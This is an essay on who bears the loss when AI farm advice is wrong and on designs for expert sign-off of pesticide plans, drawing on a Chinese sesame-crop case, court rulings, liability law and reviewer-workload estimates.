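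Requiring the expert to be involved from the start, as in engineering, would be too slow for most spray plans, but Florida's questioning test would work well. An inspector could pick five plans the agronomist had signed and ask why each field needed spraying, what else she had considered and what would have made her refuse. AI can fill in a justification form, which may become a problem for Quebec's inspectors, but the agronomist would have to answer these questions herself.

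## Who bears the loss when reviewed or unreviewed advice is wrong

If wrong advice kills a crop, the farmer bears the loss unless a law, contract or insurance policy moves it to someone else. Questioning an agronomist about the plans she signed may reveal that she approved them carelessly, but it doesn't compensate the farmer.

| Possible payer | Usual basis | Likely defence | What the farmer has to show |
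|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer | the loss stays with him by default | none needed | for an insurance claim, that the policy covers the cause |
| The AI provider | lack of reasonable care, or a defective product | the warning, the user's own choice, industry practice | the answer, the fault or defect, and that he followed the answer |
| The seller or adviser | breach of a warranty or of a duty to advise properly | a written disclaimer, or that nobody mentioned the crop | what he told the seller and what the seller recommended |
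| The expert who signed | professional negligence | missing facts, or a farmer who departed from the plan | that a competent expert would have refused |

Wu seems to have borne the whole loss. The Star on 11 August and Asia Business Daily a week later reported the damage but no compensation, and no news account mentions a lawsuit, a settlement or an insurance payment. He could still have settled privately.

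Ordinary crop insurance often doesn't cover this kind of mistake. The US federal programme covers losses from natural causes such as drought, hail and disease. It excludes losses from negligence or from failure to follow good farming practices, so a farmer who sprayed a soybean herbicide on sesame would struggle to claim for the damage.

### Chinese rulings on false chatbot answers

In June 2025 a user in China asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university doesn't have. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It corrected the error only after the user supplied the university's admissions information. It then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and the user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

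The court dismissed the claim. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. The court held that the promise of money didn't bind the company, because an AI system has no legal personality and the company had never adopted the promise as its own. It also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product. Under Chinese law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, but the user of a service generally has to prove fault.

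The court then set out three duties of care for the provider: to screen out illegal content; to warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with an immediate alert where major interests are at stake; and to use the accuracy measures common in the industry, such as retrieving documents before answering. The court found no fault because the company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen, and used document retrieval. The user also had no evidence of a loss, or that the false answer had affected any decision about applying. Neither side appealed.

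AI providers sometimes lose in court. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports a ruling against a company whose system generated false information that damaged a person's reputation. The court did not impose strict liability.

In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued a document making fault the general rule for harm involving AI, unless a statute provides otherwise. Under the document, judges should weigh how autonomous and transparent the system is, what harm it could do, what the company did to prevent that harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. They should also distinguish general models from specialised ones. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the document is guidance on existing law, though it carries considerable authority in practice.

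Physical machines fall under a stricter rule. The law professor 孙昊亮 explains in the newspaper 法治日报 that product liability covers AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars. The maker of a spray drone that misread a field boundary might therefore be liable even without fault, but the maker of a chatbot that recommended the wrong herbicide would not be liable without fault, even if each error ruined ten hectares.

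### How strong would Wu's claim be?

Wu would begin with a stronger case than the Hangzhou user, who claimed a missed opportunity and the cost of checking facts. Lawyers call this *pure economic loss*, and the court held that such a loss doesn't by itself make the provider's conduct unlawful. Wu lost physical property, and he could also use the chat log and the technicians' field inspection to show what caused the damage.

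Fault would be much harder to prove. Wu could argue that a plan to spray a whole crop from the air involves major interests, so the provider owed him an immediate alert and not just small type at the top of the chat. The provider could answer that it had warned him and searched public information as its competitors do. If no general chatbot checks its answers against the pesticide register, a test based on industry practice would help him little and give companies little reason to be the first to check.

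This defence would be weaker for a specialised farm app. A later article in 浙江法治报 (2026) distinguishes general chatbots from industry applications that users expect to be more accurate. It quotes the law professor 薛军, who thinks it is unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything a model generates, but says they must still warn users not to rely on it blindly.

Wu's complaint may help the next farmer more than it helped him. If a company knows its chatbot has recommended fomesafen for sesame and changes nothing, it can hardly claim reasonable care when the same advice destroys another farmer's crop. The Supreme People's Court has a specific rule for providers that ignore a complaint, but it covers only reputation, privacy and similar personal rights, so the second farmer would have to rely on the general rule of fault.

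Even if Wu won his claim, he might not recover the full 150,000 yuan. China's Civil Code lets a court reduce damages when the injured person shares the blame. If the court found Wu half to blame because he didn't read the herbicide's label, he would get 75,000 yuan.

### "Please verify" as a defence

Strip-Till Farmer, an American trade publication, translates the warning in Wu's app as "AI generation may be incorrect, please verify". The Hangzhou ruling suggests that such a warning helps a provider show reasonable care. It is less effective as a contract term, because the Civil Code voids clauses that exclude liability for property damage caused by gross negligence. The Code also lets a customer reject a standard term limiting the company's liability if the company failed to draw attention to it. Wu never noticed the warning.

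The defence is fairer when the user could easily have checked the answer. Anyone can look up a university's campuses in a minute. Wu could also have checked whether the fomesafen label listed sesame, so the provider has a reasonable argument there, though the label is better evidence for it than the warning. The argument is much weaker if the chatbot misidentifies a weed from a photograph, because a farmer who needs to ask can't check the answer.

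The provider might also repeat what its customer service told Litchi News, that the software only combined public information. A Munich court gave little weight to that distinction in June 2026, when it ruled that Google's AI summaries are Google's own content and not a display of search results (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The ruling is preliminary (UTS, 2026). It resulted in a temporary injunction, which stops a false statement but doesn't compensate anyone for acting on it.

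### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product was defective. The company can't exclude this liability by contract and, according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

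A commercial farmer would still get nothing under the directive for a crop like Wu's. It compensates only individuals, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as sesame grown entirely for sale. A smallholder whose family ate part of each harvest could argue that the crop had a mixed use, which the directive covers. The directive would also cover a neighbour who lost a vegetable garden to drifting herbicide, or a farm worker injured by the spray.

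Anyone suing over a spray plan faces another difficulty because, under the preamble, information such as the content of e-books is not a product. A provider could therefore argue that its software worked and merely supplied wrong information. The claimant would reply that software for writing spray plans is defective if it writes ruinous ones, and courts have not yet settled the point.

A commercial farmer in Europe can still sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law. Some countries may also allow claims under the old directive's form of liability, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that states could extend it to professional property. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

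### American law on advice and on the people who sell it

American courts have been reluctant to treat published advice as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom guide to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. But it distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. A plan that gives doses for a particular field is arguably closer to a chart than to a mushroom guide.

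A 2025 ruling on Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, is less helpful to farmers. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, a missing safety check might count as a defect, but an AI company would describe its app's choice of herbicide as expression.

A farm retailer has fewer ways to avoid responsibility for a recommendation. In most states, a seller implicitly promises that a product will suit the buyer's purpose if the seller knows that purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. A retailer who recommended fomesafen for sesame would break that promise, whether the recommendation came from an employee or from software. Retailers can disclaim the promise in writing, as many invoices and pesticide labels do. The farmer would also have to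 prove that he named the crop.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 because its website chatbot had given a passenger the wrong rules for bereavement fares. The airline tried unsuccessfully to blame the software. It also argued that the correct rules were on another page of its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. A retailer whose chatbot contradicted the labels in its own catalogue would face the same objection.

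The herbicide's manufacturer is less likely to pay when its label is correct. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the US Supreme Court let Texas peanut farmers pursue several claims over a herbicide that damaged their crops on alkaline soil. The label had recommended it for all areas where peanuts grow. A manufacturer whose label never mentioned sesame would have made no such promise about that crop.

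In China, too, a dealer may be easier to sue than a chatbot company. The pesticide regulations let users claim compensation for damage from the manufacturer or the dealer. If Wu bought the fomesafen from a shop that never told him which crops it was for, he could argue that the dealer breached its duty to explain this, but the sales record wouldn't help him prove it.

### The expert who signed

If the cooperative's agronomist had approved the Chuzhou plan, she would be the easiest person to blame, since her name would be on it and the error was visible in it. She would have a good defence if the farmer had told her the field was soybean, or had changed the mixture afterwards. Brazil's 1989 pesticide law, since replaced, divided responsibility for harm to health and the environment in a similar way. The professional was responsible for a wrong or careless prescription, the user for departing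 from it, and the dealer for selling without one. The law had no category for a software company that drafted the prescription.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-panel light led operators to believe that an open valve had closed.

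A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell a careless overseer from a scapegoat. A self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was in control. The driver was at fault, but so was the design, which relied on one bored person to notice everything. An agronomist whose employer gave her 15 seconds to review each of 100 plans would be in a similar position.

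The opposing argument is that people check more carefully when they stand to lose something from a mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave volunteers a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors from relying on the aid. However, they did not have to pay for any damage.

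The cooperative's invented figures show how liability could affect both care and caution. If 1% of plans would destroy a $20,000 crop and the agronomist catches 70% of those, the average loss from the ones she misses is

0.01 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $60 per plan

If the reviewing agronomist had to pay for every miss, she would have a strong reason to read the product label, because raising her catch rate to 85% would save her $30 a plan. But without that improvement she would expect to pay $60 a plan, twice what the cooperative spends on each review, so few agronomists would take the job. Any who did would refuse too many plans. Blocking a good plan costs the farmer $2,000 in weeds, so he would want her to refuse only if the chance of ruin exceeded about 9%. She would refuse at a far lower risk, because she would pay for ruined crops but not for weeds. Negligence law is milder because it makes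 her pay only when she was careless.

Dividing the loss according to how much control each party had would address part of Elish's concern. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a law professor explains that for accidents involving cars with driver assistance, the Supreme People's Court has drivers, manufacturers and sellers pay according to their responsibility, or equally if a court can't determine their shares. If a court treated a spray plan the same way, a provider that ignored a known error and a cooperative that set an impossible quota would share the loss with the agronomist.

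With professional liability insurance, an agronomist can pay a regular premium instead of an occasional $20,000 claim. If the insurer limited how many plans she could sign in a day, she would also have an argument against the quota. But she needs to check what the policy excludes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business liability cover. Even a policy that covers AI-drafted plans typically pays only when the agronomist is legally liable. If she took reasonable care and still missed the error, the farmer bears the loss.

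### Records that can prove a claim

肖芄, a judge at the Hangzhou court, notes that nobody can fully reproduce a chatbot's earlier output. Asking the same question again therefore proves little, and anyone who wants to prove what happened needs records from the time.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The full question and answer | whether the farmer named the crop and the method | farmer and provider |
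| Model version, hidden instructions and date | which system wrote the plan, and whether its errors were already known | provider |
| Sources shown | whether a label for the right crop supported the plan | provider, and the reviewer if she saved them |
| Reviewer's changes and reasons | what she noticed and what she let through | cooperative |
| Time spent and number of plans waiting | whether she had a real chance to check | cooperative |
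| Spray records, photographs and plant samples | whether the farmer followed the plan, and what killed the crop | farmer and contractor |

The provider holds much of the evidence a farmer would need to bring a claim against it. The Supreme People's Court has partly addressed this problem, according to the newspaper 新京报. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents or data, the court may accept the other side's claim that the material would harm that party's case. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep incident logs and every version of their on-screen warnings and terms. Farmers also have reason to save screenshots, since a company may reword its warning after a complaint.

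The record of how long a review took can help either side. If an agronomist spent fifteen seconds on a plan that killed a crop, that looks like negligence, but if the log also shows that 100 plans were due within 25 minutes, some of the blame shifts to whoever set the deadline. Software should create these records automatically, because a reviewer who reports her own hours after a crop has died has a reason to overstate them.

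Some records also need to last longer than the law requires. California requires advisers to keep their recommendations for only one year, but a persistent herbicide such as imazethapyr can harm crops planted well after that. A grower who followed an adviser's recommendation and planted too early might discover the damage only after the adviser had lawfully thrown away the record.

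## Options for a farm sign-off rule and the supply of experts

A farm sign-off rule has to work before the spraying, because a court can make someone pay for a dead crop but can't bring it back. Lawmakers could require the check at several points, from when the chatbot answers to when the drone's pump turns on. Some of these designs need far more agronomists than most farming regions have.

### Six places for a check

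The last column of the table supposes that each rule had been in force in July 2026, when Wu asked his chatbot about sesame.

| Design | Who must comply | Main cost | Easiest way around it | Would it have saved Wu's crop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | the AI provider | almost nothing | ignoring it | no, the app already had one |
| Compulsory check against pesticide registrations | the AI provider | a complete and current database | leaving out the crop | yes, if the rule covers general chatbots |
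| Expert approval of high-risk answers | the provider or deployer | reviewers' time, and delay | asking a chatbot outside the rule | probably, if the rule covers general chatbots |
| Prescription at the point of sale | seller, prescriber and buyer | a consultation before buying | using leftovers, or naming another crop | probably, if fomesafen needs a prescription |
| Approval of the whole system, with sampled audits | the provider | tests at launch and after each update | changing the system after the test | only if the tests included a case like his |
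| Lock on the spraying machine | the machine's maker and operator | a database, scanners and wrongly blocked flights | scanning a different container | probably |

Companies post warnings without being told to, because warnings cost little and help a provider greatly in court. A stronger version would appear beside the product's name, with a note that fomesafen is not permitted on sesame. But the software would have to check the registration to produce that note, and once it had done so, it might as well withhold the plan.

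The registration check is expensive to set up and maintain, but costs almost nothing per answer. Somebody has to build a database of products, crops and methods, and update it whenever a registration changes. Governments already hold these records, so it makes sense for them to publish one version that all software can read. The check's main weakness is that it can miss errors when a question is incomplete. If a farmer asks what kills broadleaf weeds without naming his crop, fomesafen could pass as a correct answer even though it may not be registered for that crop. The rule should forbid chatbots from recommending a product or dose until they have the name of the crop. It should also accept "no product is permitted" as a complete answer, since Chinese sesame growers, for example, have few usable herbicides.

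An agronomist who approves high-risk answers can also ask whether the field needs spraying at all. But the software has to classify the answers first, and if it labels a high-risk answer as low-risk, the farmer receives it unreviewed and no one notices the error. A provider that pays for every review also has a reason to define "high-risk" narrowly. The law would have to define the category by subject, such as any herbicide for a growing crop, and inspectors would need to sample the unreviewed answers.

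A prescription requirement works regardless of what the farmer has read beforehand. In Quebec, sales of the few products that required one fell sharply, but fomesafen was not among those products. The cost falls hardest on small farms, because a $30 consultation would triple the price of a $15 bottle but add only 2% to a $1,500 order.

Regulating pesticide retailers may also improve the advice they give customers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) reached that conclusion in *Governmental regulation induced pesticide retailers to provide more accurate advice*, using a 2016 survey of 242 Chinese retailers. The finding is encouraging for this design, but a survey is weaker evidence than a trial, and this one predates China's current pesticide regulations.

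Approving a whole system spreads the cost over all its users, so a $100,000 test of a service with a million users costs ten cents per user. Testers could build on existing work. *Beyond the model*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), lists several sets of test questions and argues that questions about specific local pests are more useful than questions about general biology. The Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois leads AI AgriBench, a consortium that publicly evaluates how accurate and useful farm advice systems are.

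A test covers only the questions in it, and few people writing one would think to ask about fomesafen on sesame. The system may also use material that the testers never saw. In a case study by ISDM, an Indian management school, Digital Green's head of products says Farmer.Chat can now go beyond its collected documents, such as when a farmer who has used one pesticide wants another recommendation. Experts who had approved only the documents would not have reviewed that answer.

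A lock could have stopped Wu from carrying out his plan because he used a drone, but it would not stop a farmer who uses a knapsack sprayer.

Using two of these checks together helps less if both rely on the same database. Suppose the chatbot's check, like the lock in the earlier drone example, stops 81% of forbidden plans. If the two failed independently, together they would stop 96%, but if they share a database that recognises 90% of forbidden combinations, they stop only 89%. Nearly all the forbidden plans that get through involve combinations missing from the database, which only a person or a trial strip could catch.

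### Why a rule for farm apps would miss Wu's chatbot

Wu used a general chatbot, so a rule limited to farm AI products would not have helped him. Such a rule might push farmers towards general chatbots, which would stay free and instant while specialised apps became slower and more expensive. A better rule would require any service that recommends a pesticide for a named crop to check the registration, whether or not the company sells it as a farm adviser.

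The objection that providers can't employ experts in every trade their users ask about is weak against a database check, and for a large company it may not even rule out human review. If one in 10,000 of Doubao's 382 million monthly users asked one pesticide question a month, and each review took three minutes, the company would need about 14 full-time agronomists. The real share could be many times higher, but a company of that size could afford to hire many more. Finding agronomists who between them know the weeds of every province would be harder than paying them.

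A company could also comply by refusing every pesticide question. Its users would lose good answers as well as bad ones, and some would turn to a foreign service or a downloaded model, which a national regulator can hardly control. Pesticide shops and spraying machines are easier to inspect, and a check at either would work whatever software wrote the plan, which is a good reason to pair the output rule with one of these checks.

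### How many reviewers would it take?

Digital Green's Farmer.Chat gives a sense of the numbers. Singh and colleagues reported 1.5 million queries, and the Rockefeller Foundation has since reported more than 10 million, in 15 languages. At three minutes a review and 1,600 working hours a year, the work comes to:

| Share of queries reviewed | 1.5 million queries | 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
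| All | 47 working years | 313 working years |
| 15% | 7 | 47 |
| 10% | 5 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3 |

Reviewing all of the first 1.5 million at three minutes each would have taken 75,000 hours. These totals built up over several years, so the annual burden would have been smaller. But three minutes is enough to read a label, not to diagnose a field from photographs. Reviewing a tenth of the 10 million at 15 minutes each would take 156 working years.

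*Generative AI for Farming* (Loukides, 2024) reported that Digital Green reviewed 15% of its logs by hand, the rate shown in the 15% row. Reviewing 15% of 10 million queries would take as much work as reviewing all of the first 1.5 million. If the sample is a fixed percentage, the number of reviews grows with the service and can exceed what the staff can handle. A fixed number of reviews can measure the overall error rate nearly as well, however large the service becomes.

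Farmers also tend to ask about pests at the same time of year. If a service received 10 million questions in a year, sent a tenth to reviewers, and half of those arrived within eight weeks, it would need about 90 people working 35-hour weeks during the peak, even though the whole year's reviews would take only 31 person-years of work. The service also could not move reviewers freely between queues, because someone who knows maize in western Kenya may not know rice in Bihar or speak Hindi.

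Public extension officers could share the work, but many already serve more than a thousand farmers each. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, puts the ratio at about one officer to 1,150 farmers in India and one to 5,000 in Kenya. Collis and colleagues cite an older Kenyan figure of one to 1,000. If every farmer asked four questions a year that needed approval, and each review took three minutes, the reviews would take 14% of an Indian officer's working time. In Kenya they would take 13% at the older ratio but 63% at Pethe's, leaving officers little time to visit farms.

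India's Kisan Sarathi, a public service that connects farmers with scientists, seems to show that experts can keep up. According to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026), the service has 4,767 scientists and 29.5 million registered farmers, or about 6,200 farmers per scientist. It has handled 1.92 million queries since July 2021, which is only about 80 a year per scientist. At three minutes each, those would take a scientist about four hours a year.

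The number of queries is low because most registered farmers have never asked anything. About 28.9 million of them signed up by visiting a farm science centre, and only 21,517 through the mobile app. A chatbot makes asking much easier, so planning a review service around the current number of questions would be risky.

AI advice could include expert review and still cost far less than advice in person. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports Digital Green's own figures of 3,300 rupees per farmer a year for advice in person and 33 rupees through Farmer.Chat. If an agronomist cost 300 rupees an hour, each three-minute review would cost 15 rupees. For a farmer who asked ten questions a year, reviewing every answer would raise the service's cost from 33 rupees to 183, more than five times as much but still about an eighteenth of the cost of advice in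 person. Reviewing one answer in ten would bring the cost to 48 rupees.

### What farmers would have instead

The strongest argument against compulsory review is that poor farmers may have no expert to consult instead. If approval takes three days, the advice may come after caterpillars have eaten the maize. If a provider can't find reviewers, it may withdraw the service. The farmer then asks a neighbour or the person who sells the pesticide.

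According to Pethe, government extension agents reach only 10% of India's farm households, and they are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. In the Ethiopian survey *Small-scale Farmer Pesticide Knowledge and Practice*, 41% of farmers relied mostly on retailers to know what dose to use, and another 30.5% relied mostly on other farmers. Only 4.3% had learned about pest control and spraying from government extension services.

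Shopkeepers' advice is often poor or missing, and an unreviewed chatbot could easily do better. In *What agro-input dealers know, sell and say to smallholder farmers about pesticides*, 97% of dealers in Uganda said they commonly advised customers on how to apply and handle the products, but the subject came up in only 28% of the sales that researchers observed. Price came up in 75%. In *Patterns of pesticide usage in agriculture in rural Tanzania*, most retailers said they had no formal training on the pesticides they sold, and they sometimes suggested doses above or below those on the label.

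Digital advice can also raise yields. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) reports from meta-analyses that sending farm information by mobile phone in sub-Saharan Africa and India increased yields by 4%. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) pooled six text-message experiments with 128,000 farmers in East Africa and found that the messages multiplied the odds of adopting a recommended practice by 1.22. If 20% of farmers would have adopted the practice without the messages, about 23% would adopt it with them. The effect is small, but text messages are cheap enough to be worth sending.

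Not every digital advice service works well. Devex's opinion article *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, which favours such services, counts more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries but mentions limited effects from text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso.

The 4% figure allows a rough estimate of when review would do more harm than good. Suppose that timely advice is worth 4% of a crop, that some answers would destroy the whole crop, and that a reviewer catches 70% of those. Farmers who don't get an answer in time neither gain nor lose anything.

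| Chance that advice ruins the crop | Average gain without review | Average gain with timely review | Review does net harm if this share of farmers miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 3.97% | more than 2% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.7% | more than 19% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 3.1% | more than 68% |

At a 1% rate of ruin, review would lower the average harvest if it left more than about one farmer in five without timely advice. For low-risk questions, it would do so if it left even a very small share of farmers without timely advice, so compulsory review of everything would be a mistake. Herbicides sprayed over a crop carry a higher chance of ruin, so reviewing advice about them can be worthwhile even if it causes considerable delay.

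These averages understate what a total loss means to a family without savings, which favours review. But farmers who miss out are worse off than assumed in the table if they follow a shopkeeper's bad advice, which favours letting the answer through.

The evidence on yields also comes from a different kind of advice, since the text-message programmes sent farmers prepared messages. Somebody could check the wording once before thousands of people read it. The results show that low-cost digital advice can help, and they support approving content in advance at least as strongly as they support letting a model write each answer unchecked.

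Better evidence on chatbots is coming. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Researchers help farmers install the app in half of the villages, and they measure what farmers learn, which practices they adopt, their yields and their income. The trial ends in March 2027. Its four groups don't allow a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed answers, so even a clear gain in yields wouldn't show whether sign-off is worth the delay.

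A Nigerian trial in 240 villages, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, also measures yields. All the farmers in it can use the AI tool, so it can't show how they would have done without it. IFPRI has tested Farmer.Chat in India and Kenya too, but Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* says the official results won't come out until the analysis is complete.

The farmers who gain most from AI advice, because they had no adviser before, may also be the least likely to question it. *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, a 60 Decibels survey of 450 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat, found that most were new to digital advice and trusted the AI's guidance. This is a reason to protect them with checks that take no time, beginning with the registration check.

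### Shortening the queue

Several changes would make review faster without dropping it. The most effective is for experts to approve answers to common questions before the season. These questions make up 70% of Farmer.Chat's volume. Reviewing a tenth of 10 million queries would take 31 working years, and approving the common answers in advance would cut that to about nine, assuming that common questions make up the same share of high-risk queries.

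Reusing answers makes advice less personal, but this may matter less than it seems. In the East African experiments, repeating the messages increased their effect, while more detailed information did not. But those messages recommended generally useful practices, whereas a herbicide plan is safe only for a particular crop, growth stage and spraying method.

Another approach is to refuse the question and pass it to a particular person. In *Cocoa Pesticide Advice*, the developer Neuralis describes its AgriVoice service, which does this for cocoa farmers in Ghana who speak Asante Twi. A farmer asks by voice, and the software selects an answer from passages that experts have reviewed, without writing any farm advice of its own. If it has no approved passage for a pesticide question, it tells the farmer so in Twi and sends the question to a named extension officer.

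The officer receives the farmer's original question and the reason the software stopped, so the farmer doesn't have to start again. In a second article, Neuralis says it is withholding three passages on chemicals until a Ghanaian agronomist has reviewed them, because nobody has verified the dose, how long people must stay out of the field after spraying, or how long the farmer must wait before harvesting.

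This design meets the access objection better than a bare refusal, because somebody is responsible for answering. The officer also spends time only on questions the software can't handle. But the only evidence is the developer's own account of a pilot still in preparation, and the farmer in its examples is illustrative. No farmer should use the service until a partner organisation in the cocoa trade has named the officer and staff have tested the whole route from question to reply.

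Neuralis aims for a median reply time of under one working day. It would meet that target even if 51 of 100 farmers got an answer within hours and the other 49 waited two weeks. A promise that 95% of farmers will get a reply within two days would protect them better. The pilot is also supposed to stop if a single unsafe pesticide answer reaches a farmer. That rule is admirably strict, but it depends on regular audits to detect unsafe answers.

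While the farmer waits for the officer's reply, the service could send approved advice that can't harm the crop, such as how to count the insects, which photographs to take and which products not to apply yet. For an outbreak that spreads within hours, it could offer a treatment that an agronomist has already approved for that crop and pest.

A third option is to give the chatbot to the expert. CABI, an international organisation that works on crop health, designed a prototype for extension officers and tested it in Kenya and India with people it had trained as "plant doctors", who advise farmers at local clinics. Farmers still get advice from a person, and the software may help that person advise more farmers. The number of officers still limits how many farmers can be reached, and a plant doctor who trusts the software too much could pass on its mistakes with added authority.

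These options suit different questions. A standard question can get an approved answer at once, an unusual herbicide question can go to a named officer, and an officer can use the software to work through the queue. No agronomist would have to read 10 million answers, but someone would have to pay the officers who take the difficult questions.

### What farm authorities ask for now

Official guidance seldom goes beyond the first of the six designs. After the loss in Chuzhou, the local agriculture department reminded farmers that AI information was for reference only and that they must have a person verify major farm operations. This wording may not be exact, because it comes from a post by a self-published account (街巷巡游记, 2026, *安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，AI农技建议还能信吗？*). The advice is sensible, and a farmer in Anhui can follow it by calling the 12316 hotline. But it makes the farmer, not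 the chatbot company, responsible for all the checking, and it wouldn't stop a farmer who never saw the reminder.

France has more detailed guidance, though it comes from research institutes and has no legal force. Acta's *Intelligence Artificielle Générative en agriculture* (2026) is a white paper by the network of French farm institutes, the Académie d'Agriculture and a university programme. They interviewed 16 organisations, including the pesticide makers Bayer and Syngenta. The paper makes six recommendations:

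- train all kinds of users
- start from practical needs on farms
- experiment, while keeping a critical eye on the results
- choose technology that suits the sensitivity of the data
- organise farm knowledge so that AI systems can use it
- offer farmers a clear and coherent set of services

None of these requires an expert to approve an answer before a farmer acts on it. The paper lists human validation as a way to reduce false answers, but this refers to people rating a model's answers during training, which can't stop a particular bad plan. The paper also advises developers to test a specialised tool with a set of targeted questions or have experts in the field evaluate it, which is closer to approving a whole system.

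The paper also cites research in which retrieving documents cut the rate of false answers from 68% to 10%. Even with that improvement, herbicide plans would still need expert review.

The white paper's warning about "cognitive laziness" is also relevant to sign-off. It recommends that people stay active by evaluating, correcting and combining what the AI produces, which is roughly what a reviewing agronomist should do. A government could require this for herbicide plans without much new theory, but the institutes treat it as a matter of good design and training.

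India has gone furthest in offering public AI advice. Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) reports on a voice assistant from Bharat-VISTAAR, a government platform. Kisan Sarathi, by contrast, gives farmers two-way contact with scientists. Farmers can use it to get a second opinion, but it doesn't require them to get approval before acting.

A voice assistant that answers during the call can't wait for a scientist to approve each answer. For pesticide questions, the government would have to approve answers in advance, check each one automatically against the register, or have the assistant pass the caller to an officer. The state runs both services, so it could connect them without a new law and send Bharati AI's hardest herbicide questions to the scientists who now handle about 80 queries a year each.
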